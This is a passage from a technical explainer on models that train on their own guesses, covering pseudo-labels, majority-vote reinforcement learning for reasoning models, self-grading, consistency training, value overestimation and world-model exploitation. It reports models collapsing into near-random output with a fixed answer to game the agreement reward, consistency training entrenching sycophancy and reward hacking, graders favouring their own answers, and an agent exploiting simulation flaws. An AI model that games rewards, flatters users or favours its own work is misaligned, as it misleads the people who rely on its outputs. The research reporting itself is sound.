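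Wen and colleagues then made a second set of guesses by grouping nearby points. For five passes, they added these to the network's own predictions and used the sum as pseudo-labels. This helped most at the start of training and less the later they did it. On real images, they found the groups with a network that had learned to describe photographs without labels or pseudo-labels. Starting from these groups raised accuracy by an average of 7% on four datasets, although part of the gain came from carefully choosing which images to label.

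Even a loop that helps at first can do harm if it runs for too long. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) studies linear regression in which each model trains on the previous one's predictions. Refitting mostly removes noise from the original labels at first and mostly removes signal later, so the error falls and then rises. For example, if each round keeps 95% of the signal and 60% of the noise, 86% of the signal and 22% of the noise remain after three rounds. After thirty, almost no noise remains, but only about 21% of the signal is left. The paper gives a rule for stopping near the best round without extra labelled data. It doesn't cover neural networks or loops that filter their pseudo-labels.

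### Guesses that decide which variables to keep

Pseudo-labels can also do damage before the final model is trained. When there are thousands of variables and few examples, statisticians often begin by screening, keeping only the variables most closely related to the labels. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) study what happens when the labels come from a chain of models, each trained on the labels of the one before.

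In the main theoretical case, each model has fewer training examples than variables, so it can recover only part of the true relationship. If the variables are unrelated, the average share that survives each generation equals the number of examples divided by the number of variables. With half as many examples as variables, about 3% is left after five generations. Eventually, screening for the variables that matter is no better than picking variables at random. If 3 of 1,000 variables matter and the screening keeps 100, it then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping all three.

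Zhang and Chen also ran tests on a real dataset about riboflavin (vitamin B2), with 71 observations of the activity of 4,088 genes. Over the generations, three screening methods chose sets of genes that overlapped less and less with the sets they chose from the real labels. Predictions got worse even when Zhang and Chen trained the final model on real labels, because it couldn't use genes that the screening had removed. Enough true labels could still have corrected the network in the cat example, but here they can't correct the model unless someone repeats the screening.

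Using real labels for half the observations reduced the damage. Keeping all the earlier data generally worked better, though less reliably for one of the three screening methods. Both remedies can fail when the variables are strongly correlated. An irrelevant variable can then rank above a relevant one, and more data with the same labels only makes the wrong ranking more precise.

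## Reasoning models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

A language model can also guess its own labels, usually by majority vote for mathematics problems. Developers are interested in this because reinforcement learning, which has made models much better at mathematics and programming, normally needs questions with known answers. Those are expensive to collect, and the answers to the hardest questions may be unknown.

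### A vote in place of an answer key

Two methods from 2025 work in almost the same way. Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the questions of a test, without their answers, before it takes the test. Self-Rewarded Training, the method in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, mostly uses separate training questions. Each update has five steps:

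1. The program picks a batch of questions and samples many answers to each from the current model.
2. It finds the most common final answer to each question.
3. It gives a reward of 1 to every sample with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. It subtracts the question's average reward from each reward. The result is the sample's advantage.
5. Training makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

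Suppose 9 of 20 samples answer "12", 7 answer "15" and the other 4 each give a different answer. The average reward is 0.45, so each "12" has an advantage of 0.55 and every other sample has −0.45. If 12 is correct, a true label would have produced the same update. If 15 is correct, training has made seven correct solutions less likely. When all 20 samples agree, every advantage is zero and the question no longer affects the model.

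Other methods reward confidence and need no vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from uniform, averaged over the answer. Entropy rewards penalise uncertainty at each token. If the model gives two tokens 50% each, the entropy is 0.69, and if it gives one 90% and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.33. This shift raises the reward by the same amount whichever token is right.

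### Two questions with opposite outcomes

Suppose a model answers a geometry question correctly 45% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and gives various other answers the remaining 20%. For an algebra question, the shares of the right answer and the main wrong answer are the other way round. If the leading answer always wins the vote, and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.5, accuracy changes as follows:

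| Rounds | Geometry | Algebra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| 1 | 55% | 29% | 42% |
| 3 | 73% | 17% | 45% |
| 5 | 86% | 9% | 47% |
| 10 | 98% | 1% | 50% |

Accuracy approaches 100% on the geometry question and 0% on the algebra question. The average rises toward 50% because the untrained model's majority vote is right on one of the two questions. A developer who looks only at the average could therefore miss the drop in algebra accuracy. In this example, training makes a single answer as accurate as the majority vote but can't improve the vote.

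That is useful because one answer takes much less compute than a vote. But the chance that eight attempts at the algebra question include at least one correct answer would fall from 97% (1 − 0.65⁸) before training to about 10% after ten rounds, so even a perfect verifier would usually have no correct answer to pick.

Real votes are noisier than this. With 32 samples, an answer the model gives 45% of the time beats one it gives 35% of the time in only about three quarters of votes, so some updates reinforce the less common answer.

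### Early gains, then one answer for everything

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. Each update used 16 questions, with 32 samples per question. Separate copies were trained on three sets of questions: 12,000 from the MATH collection, 919 from past years of the AIME (an American school competition), and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. All the copies were then tested on other competition problems.

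At its best, each copy was about twice as accurate as the original model. Training on MATH and AIME with voting worked about as well as training with the true answers. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast with voting as with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the level eventually reached with true answers, and then fell steeply. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

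As accuracy fell, the model's reward jumped. Its outputs had become nearly random strings of tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the highest possible reward because all 32 samples agree. The image network that gave every picture the same list of numbers had reached the same useless solution.

The team also trained the model on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and accuracy didn't collapse. The model soon gave the same answer to a given problem nearly every time, which left it with no advantages to learn from.

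Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without such a collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, basing rewards on either majority votes or true answers. The majority answer's share of the samples rose much faster with votes. That share soon reached its limit, and accuracy levelled off at around update 125.

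Accuracy on those problems was 7.5% before training, 22.1% after TTRL and 62.7% after training on the true answers. The last figure isn't a fair measure of skill, because the model had trained on the test answers. But a model that answers consistently and is right only 22% of the time must be repeating wrong answers to most of the problems.

### Whether training only sharpens

He and colleagues argue that every reward computed from a model's own outputs sharpens the preferences the model started with, as in the geometry and algebra example. This training helps if the model tends to be more confident when it is right, and otherwise does harm. With every such method they tried, accuracy rose and then fell, and when it fell depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. They propose using the number of updates before collapse to estimate, with little compute, how much a model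 would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, object that models train on many questions at once. Each update adds up the pushes from a batch of questions and changes parameters that all of them share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own push accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote on the algebra question therefore hardly affects the model's answer to that question. The effect of wrong votes depends on whether those in a batch push the model in a common direction.

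Suppose a batch has 256 questions and each push has length 1. Every true label's push includes a useful part of length 0.15 that all the questions share, which is close to what Wilson and colleagues measured. The useful parts add up to about 38. Now suppose 64 of the votes are wrong, and each wrong vote adds an error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of only about √64 = 8. If they all point the same way, their sum has a length of 64, which is much larger than the useful part's 38.

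To find out which case applies, they computed the updates that different rewards would produce from the same sampled answers. They compared directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, corrected for the noise of a finite batch:

| Reward | Samples with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true-label update |
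|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, 20% flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True labels, 30% flipped at random | 31% | 1.04 |
| True labels, 10% flipped by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| True labels, 20% flipped by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True labels, 30% flipped by length | 31% | −0.13 |

(Values above 1 come from sampling error.) Random flips make the average update smaller but don't change its direction. Flipping the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones gives the errors a common direction, and at 31% the update points slightly away from the right direction. Majority-vote errors behaved like random flips on all five models tested. Wilson and colleagues predict that voting will fail where a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions, as with a widespread misconception.

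The comparison leaves out every question whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because true labels produce no update on those questions. This removed 92 of 256 questions in one batch. When all the answers are wrong, a vote still rewards the most common one, so the close match doesn't cover the questions on which voting seems most likely to mislead.

Their training runs did include such questions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates and tested it on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were in the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would explain. Only about 4% of the majority answers that had been correct became wrong.

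True labels still worked better. On a broader set of 500 problems, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on voted labels and to 84.5% after training on true labels. The errors in successive updates overlapped slightly, with an average cosine of 0.03, so they built up a little faster than random errors would.

### Why more questions can cause collapse

Shared parameters may also explain why a model ends up giving one answer to everything. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studies a simplified model in which every question has two possible answers. The log-odds between them are the sum of a part specific to the question and a shared part weighted by λ. The shared part represents anything that pushes all answers in the same direction, such as a habit of answering with a particular number.

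If half of the questions lean towards each answer, their pushes on the shared part cancel out at first. Then chance tips the shared part slightly towards one answer. This strengthens the majorities for that answer and weakens the others, so the next votes tip the shared part further. This continues until the questions have settled on their own answers. When each vote uses three samples, a question has settled enough to resist the pull of the shared part once its leading answer has a share of about 79%.

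If there are *N* questions, each one's own part receives only 1/*N* of the training, while the shared part learns from all of them. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle, and the shared bias has more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, the model collapsed when

λ² × *N* × ln(0.096/*F*)

exceeded about 2.6. Here *F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), and *p* is the leading answer's initial share. If λ is 0.1, the limit is about 370 questions when *p* is 60% and about 1,900 when *p* is 70%. At 80%, the model doesn't collapse however many questions there are.

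The value of λ in this example is arbitrary, but real models show a similar pattern. Ding reports that He and colleagues found training stable with up to 128 problems, while with 512 or more the models consistently learned to earn rewards without being right. In a small language-model-style network that Ding trained, removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. But forecasts for individual runs were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

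### How much exploration a single question needs

A developer can also try to keep a model from committing to one answer by adding a term to the reward or loss that keeps the answers spread out. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, call any such term exploration and calculate how strong it must be. They study one question at a time.

In the simplest case, the model's reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a term with strength *c* pulls all the answers towards equal probability. With *n* possible answers, the outcome changes at two values of *c*, 1/*n* and *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), which are 0.1 and 0.28 for ten answers. One answer takes most of the probability if *c* is below 0.1, and all ten end up equally likely if it is above 0.28. In between, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. If one answer leads and the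 rest are equal, stopping the leader's share from growing takes a strength of 0.18 when that share is 20% and almost 0.28 when it is 45%, so a weaker pull is enough to preserve exploration early in training.

With a majority-vote reward and 16 samples, the thresholds rise to 0.36 and 0.77, so a setting that works for one reward can fail for another.

Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their order. It could keep the right answer to the algebra question among the samples, but training needs something that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones to move it into the lead.

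### Where the findings conflict

Under both the sharpening theory and the threshold theory, which treat each question separately, the answer that leads at the start wins unless exploration holds it back. The 13 corrected majorities that Wilson and colleagues found contradict these theories if they are applied to a whole network. The evidence favours Wilson and colleagues here, because a network can learn something from one question that helps with another. Similarly, in experiments reported by He and colleagues, training on small datasets avoided collapse even when every initial majority was wrong. The claim that voting only sharpens a model's preferences is therefore too strong. Sharpening probably still accounts for much of the gain, since in the 20-update run the accuracy of a single answer rose by 24 percentage points, while that of a 64-sample vote rose by less than 3.

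Similar updates at the start of training don't rule out collapse later. Wilson and colleagues followed training for 20 updates, but accuracy on DAPO took at least 400 to peak. Errors that are scattered at first could start to share a direction as a common bias grows, and the slight overlap between successive errors is consistent with this. Measuring that overlap until collapse would test the idea.

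The practical advice is harder to reconcile. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions, because repeating the same ones may let errors on them accumulate. The experiments of He and colleagues and Ding's theory favour a small set, because the model can settle on its answers before it learns to give one answer to everything. Batch size is separate from the total number of questions, so a developer could draw large batches from a small collection. But a small collection gives the model less to learn from, and a model can be stable even when the answers it has settled on are wrong.

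### Models that grade their own answers

Voting works only if a program can tell whether two answers are the same, which rules out essays and most advice. Developers can instead have the model grade its own answers, but it may rate them above equally good work from elsewhere, a problem called self-preference. A grade based on the model's own probabilities almost inevitably favors its own output, because models mostly write text to which they assign high probability.

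A grader's general preference for its own work does no harm when all the answers come from the same model. If the grader adds one point to every grade, the average also rises by one, so each answer's advantage, its grade minus the average, stays the same. The preference matters when the model's answers compete with answers from people or other models. If a grader picks its own answer over an equally good human one 60% of the time, 60% of the answers in a dataset built from those choices will be its own.

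A model's preferences among its own answers don't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues found that on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the update from a self-certainty reward had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the update from true labels. The similarity rose to 0.97 when they controlled for answer length, so much of the error came from a preference related to length. On two instruction-tuned Llama models, it was only 0.76 to 0.79 even with that control.

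Graders can also train on their own verdicts. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to decide which of two responses is better. For each pair, the model gives several verdicts, scored −1 for the first response and +1 for the second. The program adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. If the current average is −0.2 and the past average is 0.5, the sum is 0.3 and the label still favours the second response. As with the averaged teachers in image recognition, the past average can override a brief change but can't correct a lasting mistake. The model also gets a small extra reward when its written reasons are similar to those in its other samples.

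Qwen3-8B averaged 70.9 across five benchmarks before training, 71.7 after training with plain majority voting, 72.5 with human labels and 73.5 with ConsistRM. Majority voting alone lowered the score on one benchmark from 78.8 to 74.2. ConsistRM also made verdicts depend less on the order of the two responses. These benchmarks test whether a grader picks the better response, but they don't measure whether it favours its own responses.

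### When the consistent behaviour is bad

Agreement can also reinforce bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, which encourages a model to behave the same way across different samples or versions of a prompt.

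Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes only the given tests. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that develops after narrow training, such as training on risky financial advice. Spurious correlations are misleading shortcuts, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions "ambiance". Sycophancy is agreeing with users who are wrong. To test for it, Africa and Mani had users suggest an incorrect greatest common divisor and ask the model to confirm it.

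The table shows how often the bad behaviour became rarer across runs, and the average change in percentage points for two of the methods:

| Behaviour | Runs in which it became rarer | Bias-augmented training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

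Both methods pair a plain prompt with one that contains a cue, such as a user's mistaken opinion. Bias-augmented training teaches the model to answer the prompt with the cue as it would the plain one. Activation training instead matches the network's internal activity on the two prompts.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency removes behaviour that varies and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. They found that outputs from a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

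A control experiment complicates this explanation. When models were trained on a single answer of their own to each prompt, with no selection or revision, reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points on average and sycophancy barely changed. Sycophancy rose by 7.8 points when models revised their own drafts and by 6.0 when they graded their own answers. Training on self-generated text alone therefore seems to explain much of the fall in reward hacking, while selection and revision seem to produce the rise in sycophancy.

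The effect of consistency training also depends on the starting model. Among the Llama 3.1 versions compared, it raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base models but left it about the same in models already trained on human feedback. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and testing for harmful behaviour again afterwards. They induced the misbehaviour on purpose, so faults that arise naturally might respond differently.

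Rewarding consistency can make a model safer if the model changes bad behaviour to match good principles. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe how it handles various kinds of request, then rewarded it for following its own description. A panel of graders, all played by the same model with different ethical outlooks, judged whether it had. Its failure rate on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful content, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, and its refusals of harmless requests did not increase much.

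The method can also work in reverse, changing the description to match the behaviour. Another model could then predict the trained model's refusals 92% of the time, up from 36%. A model that admits it will help with harmful requests is easier to monitor but no safer. The drop in harmful answers depended on the model's stated rules being better than its behaviour, and those rules came from its earlier training.

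### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before accuracy drops. In the Self-Rewarded Training experiments, the team held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to those problems to choose when to stop. Accuracy on the other tests was close to its best at that point.

The same team's fixed votes, mentioned in the previous section, made training more stable than live voting did, with similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that fixed labels from the original Qwen3-4B-Base were nearly as accurate as live votes but produced far less of the update that true labels would. The two results come from different models and measure different things, so fixed labels may be slower but safer.

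Easier questions also help. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* trained a model on only the third of DAPO questions where the original model's majority was largest, a selection that requires no true answers. The model didn't collapse in three passes over these questions, and its accuracy was comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with true answers. This fits Ding's theory, in which questions with a clear leading answer resist a shared bias. It also fits the sharpening theory if large majorities are more often right.

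Yang and colleagues weighted votes by confidence and gave less weight to questions on which the samples contained very few different answers. Their best result on AIME 2024 was 23.5%, compared with 22.1% for TTRL, a difference of seven correct answers out of 480 (30 problems with 16 attempts at each). On AMC, another school competition, the same version scored 56.5%, compared with 52.3% for TTRL.

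Ding tried a bonus for varying the answers across a batch, so that the model couldn't give the same answer to every question. The bonus prevented that bias in the small network, but a different shared bias then took over, and accuracy still fell.

Hwang and Hwang instead reward rare answers within each question. The bonus is *c* times −ln(share), where the share is the fraction of samples that give the same answer. If seven of eight samples agree, each of the seven earns 1 + 0.13*c*, and the eighth earns 2.08*c*. The eighth earns more if *c* is above 0.51, so a bonus stronger than that should stop the majority from taking over completely.

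The threshold also depends on where the program adds the bonus. GRPO, a common version of the training algorithm, divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. With seven samples agreeing, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the value of agreeing. A bonus added after the division has to be about three times as large to outweigh that value.

They tested the bonus on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the leading answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems that had no strong initial favourite had collapsed onto one answer after 200 updates. Adding the bonus before the division, with *c* at 0.6, reduced this to at most 2%. Adding the same bonus after the division left it at 62% to 77%.

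With the bonus, a single answer was right 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% without it. But 32 samples included at least one right answer for 71.0% of the problems, up from 56.1%, which helps if something else can pick out the right one. When a separate grading model chose among 32 answers, it was right 56.9% of the time with the bonus and 52.6% without it. It was right 60.3% of the time when it chose among answers from the original model, which had not trained on its own votes.

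## Reinforcement learners that trust their own value estimates and simulations

The language models in the previous section supplied their own rewards. In most reinforcement learning, rewards come from outside the learner, such as points in a game, but the learner still trains partly on its own guesses. A program that learns to act, called an agent, may wait thousands of steps for a reward, so it estimates how much reward lies ahead and uses its later estimates to correct its earlier ones. Some agents also practise in a simulation that a neural network has learned from recordings. The agent then trains on any errors in the estimates or the simulation.

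### False values that satisfy the equation

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of an action in a given situation, or state, is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.99, a reward *k* steps later is multiplied by 0.99^*k*, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100.

The Bellman equation connects the values of successive steps:

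value of this action = reward + 0.99 × value of the next action,

averaged over whatever can happen next. True values satisfy it everywhere, so many algorithms adjust their estimates until the two sides match. The gap between the sides is the Bellman error, which measures only whether the estimates are consistent with each other and with the recorded rewards. The gap between an estimate and the true value is the value error, and researchers usually can't measure it because they don't know the true value.

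Suppose the data contain a single step, in which an agent acts in state A, gets a reward of 0 and arrives in state B. In B, the policy would choose an action that does not appear in the data. That action would also give a reward of 0 and end the game, so the true value of both actions is 0. But a network could give the untried action a value of 100 and the recorded action a value of 99. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bellman error on the data is then 99 − (0 + 0.99 × 100) = 0, while the value error of the recorded action is 99. The Bellman error is also 0 for any other value of the untried action, as long as the recorded action's value is 0.99 times that number, so infinitely many wrong answers fit the data.

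*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that the Bellman error can mislead even when no data are missing. If every estimate is 1 too high, the errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation nearly cancel, leaving a Bellman error of 0.01. If each estimate is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the size of the Bellman error in a game without chance events is 0.01 when two successive estimates err in the same direction and 1.99 when they don't, which averages 1. The second set of estimates is as accurate as the first, but its average Bellman error is a hundred times larger.

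Their theorem gives the exact relationship. The Bellman error of a step is its value error minus 0.99 times the value error of the next step. Applying this repeatedly gives

value error = *e*₀ + 0.99*e*₁ + 0.99²*e*₂ + …,

where *e*₀ is the expected Bellman error now, *e*₁ the one a step later, and so on. The weights add up to 100. If the Bellman error is zero everywhere the policy leads, the values must be right. In the example, the policy leads to the untried action, whose Bellman error of 100 doesn't show up in the data. Even with every step included, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

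Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots by training networks to predict the values of an expert policy. One method adjusted both sides of the equation to bring them together. The other held the right-hand side fixed as a target, adjusted only the left, and refreshed the target from time to time. The data came either from the expert policy itself or from noisier versions of it. (A noise level of 0.1 means a random action 10% of the time and small random changes to the rest.) These are the results for the humanoid robot, with the Bellman error squared and averaged, and the value error as a share of the average true value:

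| Data | Bellman error, both sides adjusted | Value error, both sides adjusted | Bellman error, fixed target | Value error, fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's own steps | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| Noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 137.83 | 3% |
| Noise 0.3 | 0.16 | 70% | 633.68 | 9% |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

Choosing between the methods by Bellman error would give the wrong one in every row. With noisy data, the fixed target gave more accurate values on all five robots.

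Adjusting both sides lets training reduce the Bellman error by changing the estimates for untried actions, as in the example with 99 and 100. A fixed target prevents this, much as stop-gradient did in Chen and He's image network. Training with a fixed target still depends on the network estimating the values of untried actions reasonably well from similar recorded ones, and the loss it minimises is no better a guide to accuracy than the Bellman error. The Bellman error does have some use, since on the expert's own steps it correlated strongly with the value error among networks trained by the same method.

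### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

People want agents that look for better actions rather than only evaluate a fixed policy, and this search adds a bias. In Q-learning, a standard method, the training target for each step uses the highest estimate among the actions available at the next step.

Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate is off by a uniformly random amount between −1 and 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten is 0.82 on average, because picking the highest favours actions whose errors happen to be positive. With *m* actions, this average is (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1), or 0.33 for two actions and 0.98 for a hundred. The excess then becomes part of the target for the previous step, where the agent again picks the highest estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the overestimate would build up to about 81 if every step added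 the same bias and nothing corrected it.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that the errors don't have to be independent. If the actions are equally good and the estimates are right on average but not all correct, the highest one is always too high. They also checked DQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, by comparing its estimates with the rewards it went on to collect in Atari games. It overestimated in all 49 games they tested.

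An overestimate does no harm if it is the same for every action, because the agent still ranks the actions correctly. But the errors usually differ between actions. In the games Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores dropped as its value estimates rose sharply.

The remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the next action and an older copy to estimate that action's value. If the two networks make different mistakes, the older copy gives a more accurate estimate for an action that the current network overrates. The median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%.

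An older copy of a network shares many of its errors, though, so some overestimation remains. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, instead trained two value functions, although the two shared some layers. Their method reduced overestimation further and outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that keeps acting in its environment will correct many of its overestimates. If it overvalues a move, it makes the move, gets less reward than it expected and lowers the estimate. Underestimates are harder to correct, because the agent avoids the move and learns nothing more about it. An agent that has to learn from a fixed dataset can't test its overestimates either.

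In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents simultaneously to control a simulated one-legged robot, using the same algorithm and data. Only the first agent controlled the robot, so only the moves it overrated were tested. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged.

More varied data didn't solve the problem. An agent trained on a million steps of deliberately exploratory play still had unstable estimates and performed poorly. Another, trained on a million steps of expert play, soon abandoned the expert's actions for others that it overrated, and failed to learn the task.

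Fujimoto and colleagues call the cause extrapolation error, meaning unrealistic values for actions that are missing from the data. To keep the agent close to the data, they use a separate network to propose actions that resemble the recorded ones. The agent makes small adjustments to these proposals and picks the one with the highest estimated value. They also train two value networks and give more weight to the lower estimate, which lowers the values of unfamiliar states, where the two networks are more likely to disagree. In every task, the agent matched or outperformed the policy that had collected the data.

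*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar pattern on several Atari games. The existing algorithms did worse than the policy that collected the data, and a version of the same remedy did best.

Staying close to the data also limits how much an agent can improve. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) proposes a looser rule that lets the agent use any action found in the data, however rare. If the recorded player turned left only 5% of the time but turning left is best, the agent can turn left every time, though it still can't use a move that nobody recorded.

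### Moves that work only in the simulation

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after each action. An agent can practise in it cheaply and without risking damage to a robot. But the agent searches for whatever earns the most reward in the simulation, which may include moves that succeed only because the simulation is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent that exploited errors in its simulation of a game where the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on 10,000 games of random play, then trained a small agent entirely inside it. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When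 a fireball did start to form, the agent could move so as to make it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent could also see the simulation's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

As with a language model, a temperature setting controls how random the simulation is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each one over 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
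|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent scored almost perfectly in the simulation but did no better than random play in the real game. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the fireballs appear and the agent's tricks less reliable, but too much randomness made the game too hard to learn. The best agent's scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556.

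The simulated scores did not show that 1.15 was the best setting, and they were highest for the agent with the lowest real score. Although the agents trained only in the simulation, choosing among them required scores from the real game.

A more accurate simulation wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulation as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from their real performance. When the set of possible policies is large enough, essentially every simulation is exploitable unless it ranks all of them correctly or rates them all the same, and one that rates them all the same is useless for training. The proof shows that such a pair exists, not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a simulation can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation.

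### Pessimism, short rollouts and fresh trials

One way to guard against exploitation is to train several world models, called an ensemble, and distrust plans on which they disagree. Suppose three models predict total rewards of 9, 10 and 11 for one plan and 0, 12 and 30 for another. The second plan has the higher average, but a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by its lowest prediction will choose the first. An ensemble doesn't help when all its models make the same mistake. Researchers disagree about how much pessimism an agent needs. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) presents a method that keeps the ensemble but has no explicit pessimism.

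Another common safeguard is to keep simulated sequences, or rollouts, short, according to a later survey also called *World Models* (2026). If a simulation has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, 86% of 15-step rollouts contain no error, compared with fewer than one in a million 1,400-step rollouts. The agent starts each rollout from a recorded state, so it never gets far from real data.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans over a short horizon and replans at every step. On one task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, its predicted rewards stayed close to the actual ones. The researchers think the short horizon is probably the reason, and that replanning may also help.

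But a short rollout often ends before the reward arrives. The agent must then estimate the remaining value, and that estimate can be wrong in all the ways described above. Short rollouts therefore reduce simulation errors partly by relying more on value estimates.

New trials in the real environment correct both. Ha and Schmidhuber had already proposed repeating a cycle in which the agent acts there, the world model learns from the new recordings, and the agent practises in the improved model. Their fireball game was simple enough to need only one round of this cycle.

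### World-model agents in 2025 and 2026

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Hafner and colleagues report that no earlier agent had done it without playing the game during training. Dreamer 4 first learns to imitate the recorded play, then improves by practising in its world model. Each practice run starts from a recorded situation. To limit how far the agent strays from the recordings, which are its outside signal, training penalises the policy for moving too far from a frozen copy of the imitator.

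Robots can run new trials in the real world, but these are slow and expensive. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies in a world model that generates video. Such a model may show a robot grasping an object when the same movements would fail in reality, and training then rewards those movements. To limit this, *WoVR* starts some rollouts shortly before critical moments, especially ones where the current policy fails. After a first stage of training, it also collects new trials with the improved policy and uses them to update the world model.

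Jiang and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO, a benchmark of robot tasks in a conventional simulator, which stands in for the real world. The method raised the average success rate of a policy trained on very few demonstrations from 40.5% to 69.5%, using 2,500 trials for each group of ten tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of trials reached 44.6%. An earlier method that never updated its world model reached 50.9% and made no progress on the longest tasks. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the updates, because Jiang and colleagues also used a more accurate video model. A successor, *WoVR+* (2026), extends the approach to robots with several cameras and to longer tasks.

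Other systems filter the simulated experience before training on it. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a strict filter discards useful experience, while a loose one lets in situations the model can't predict. *RENEW* (2026) proposes using preference data to repair the world model itself.

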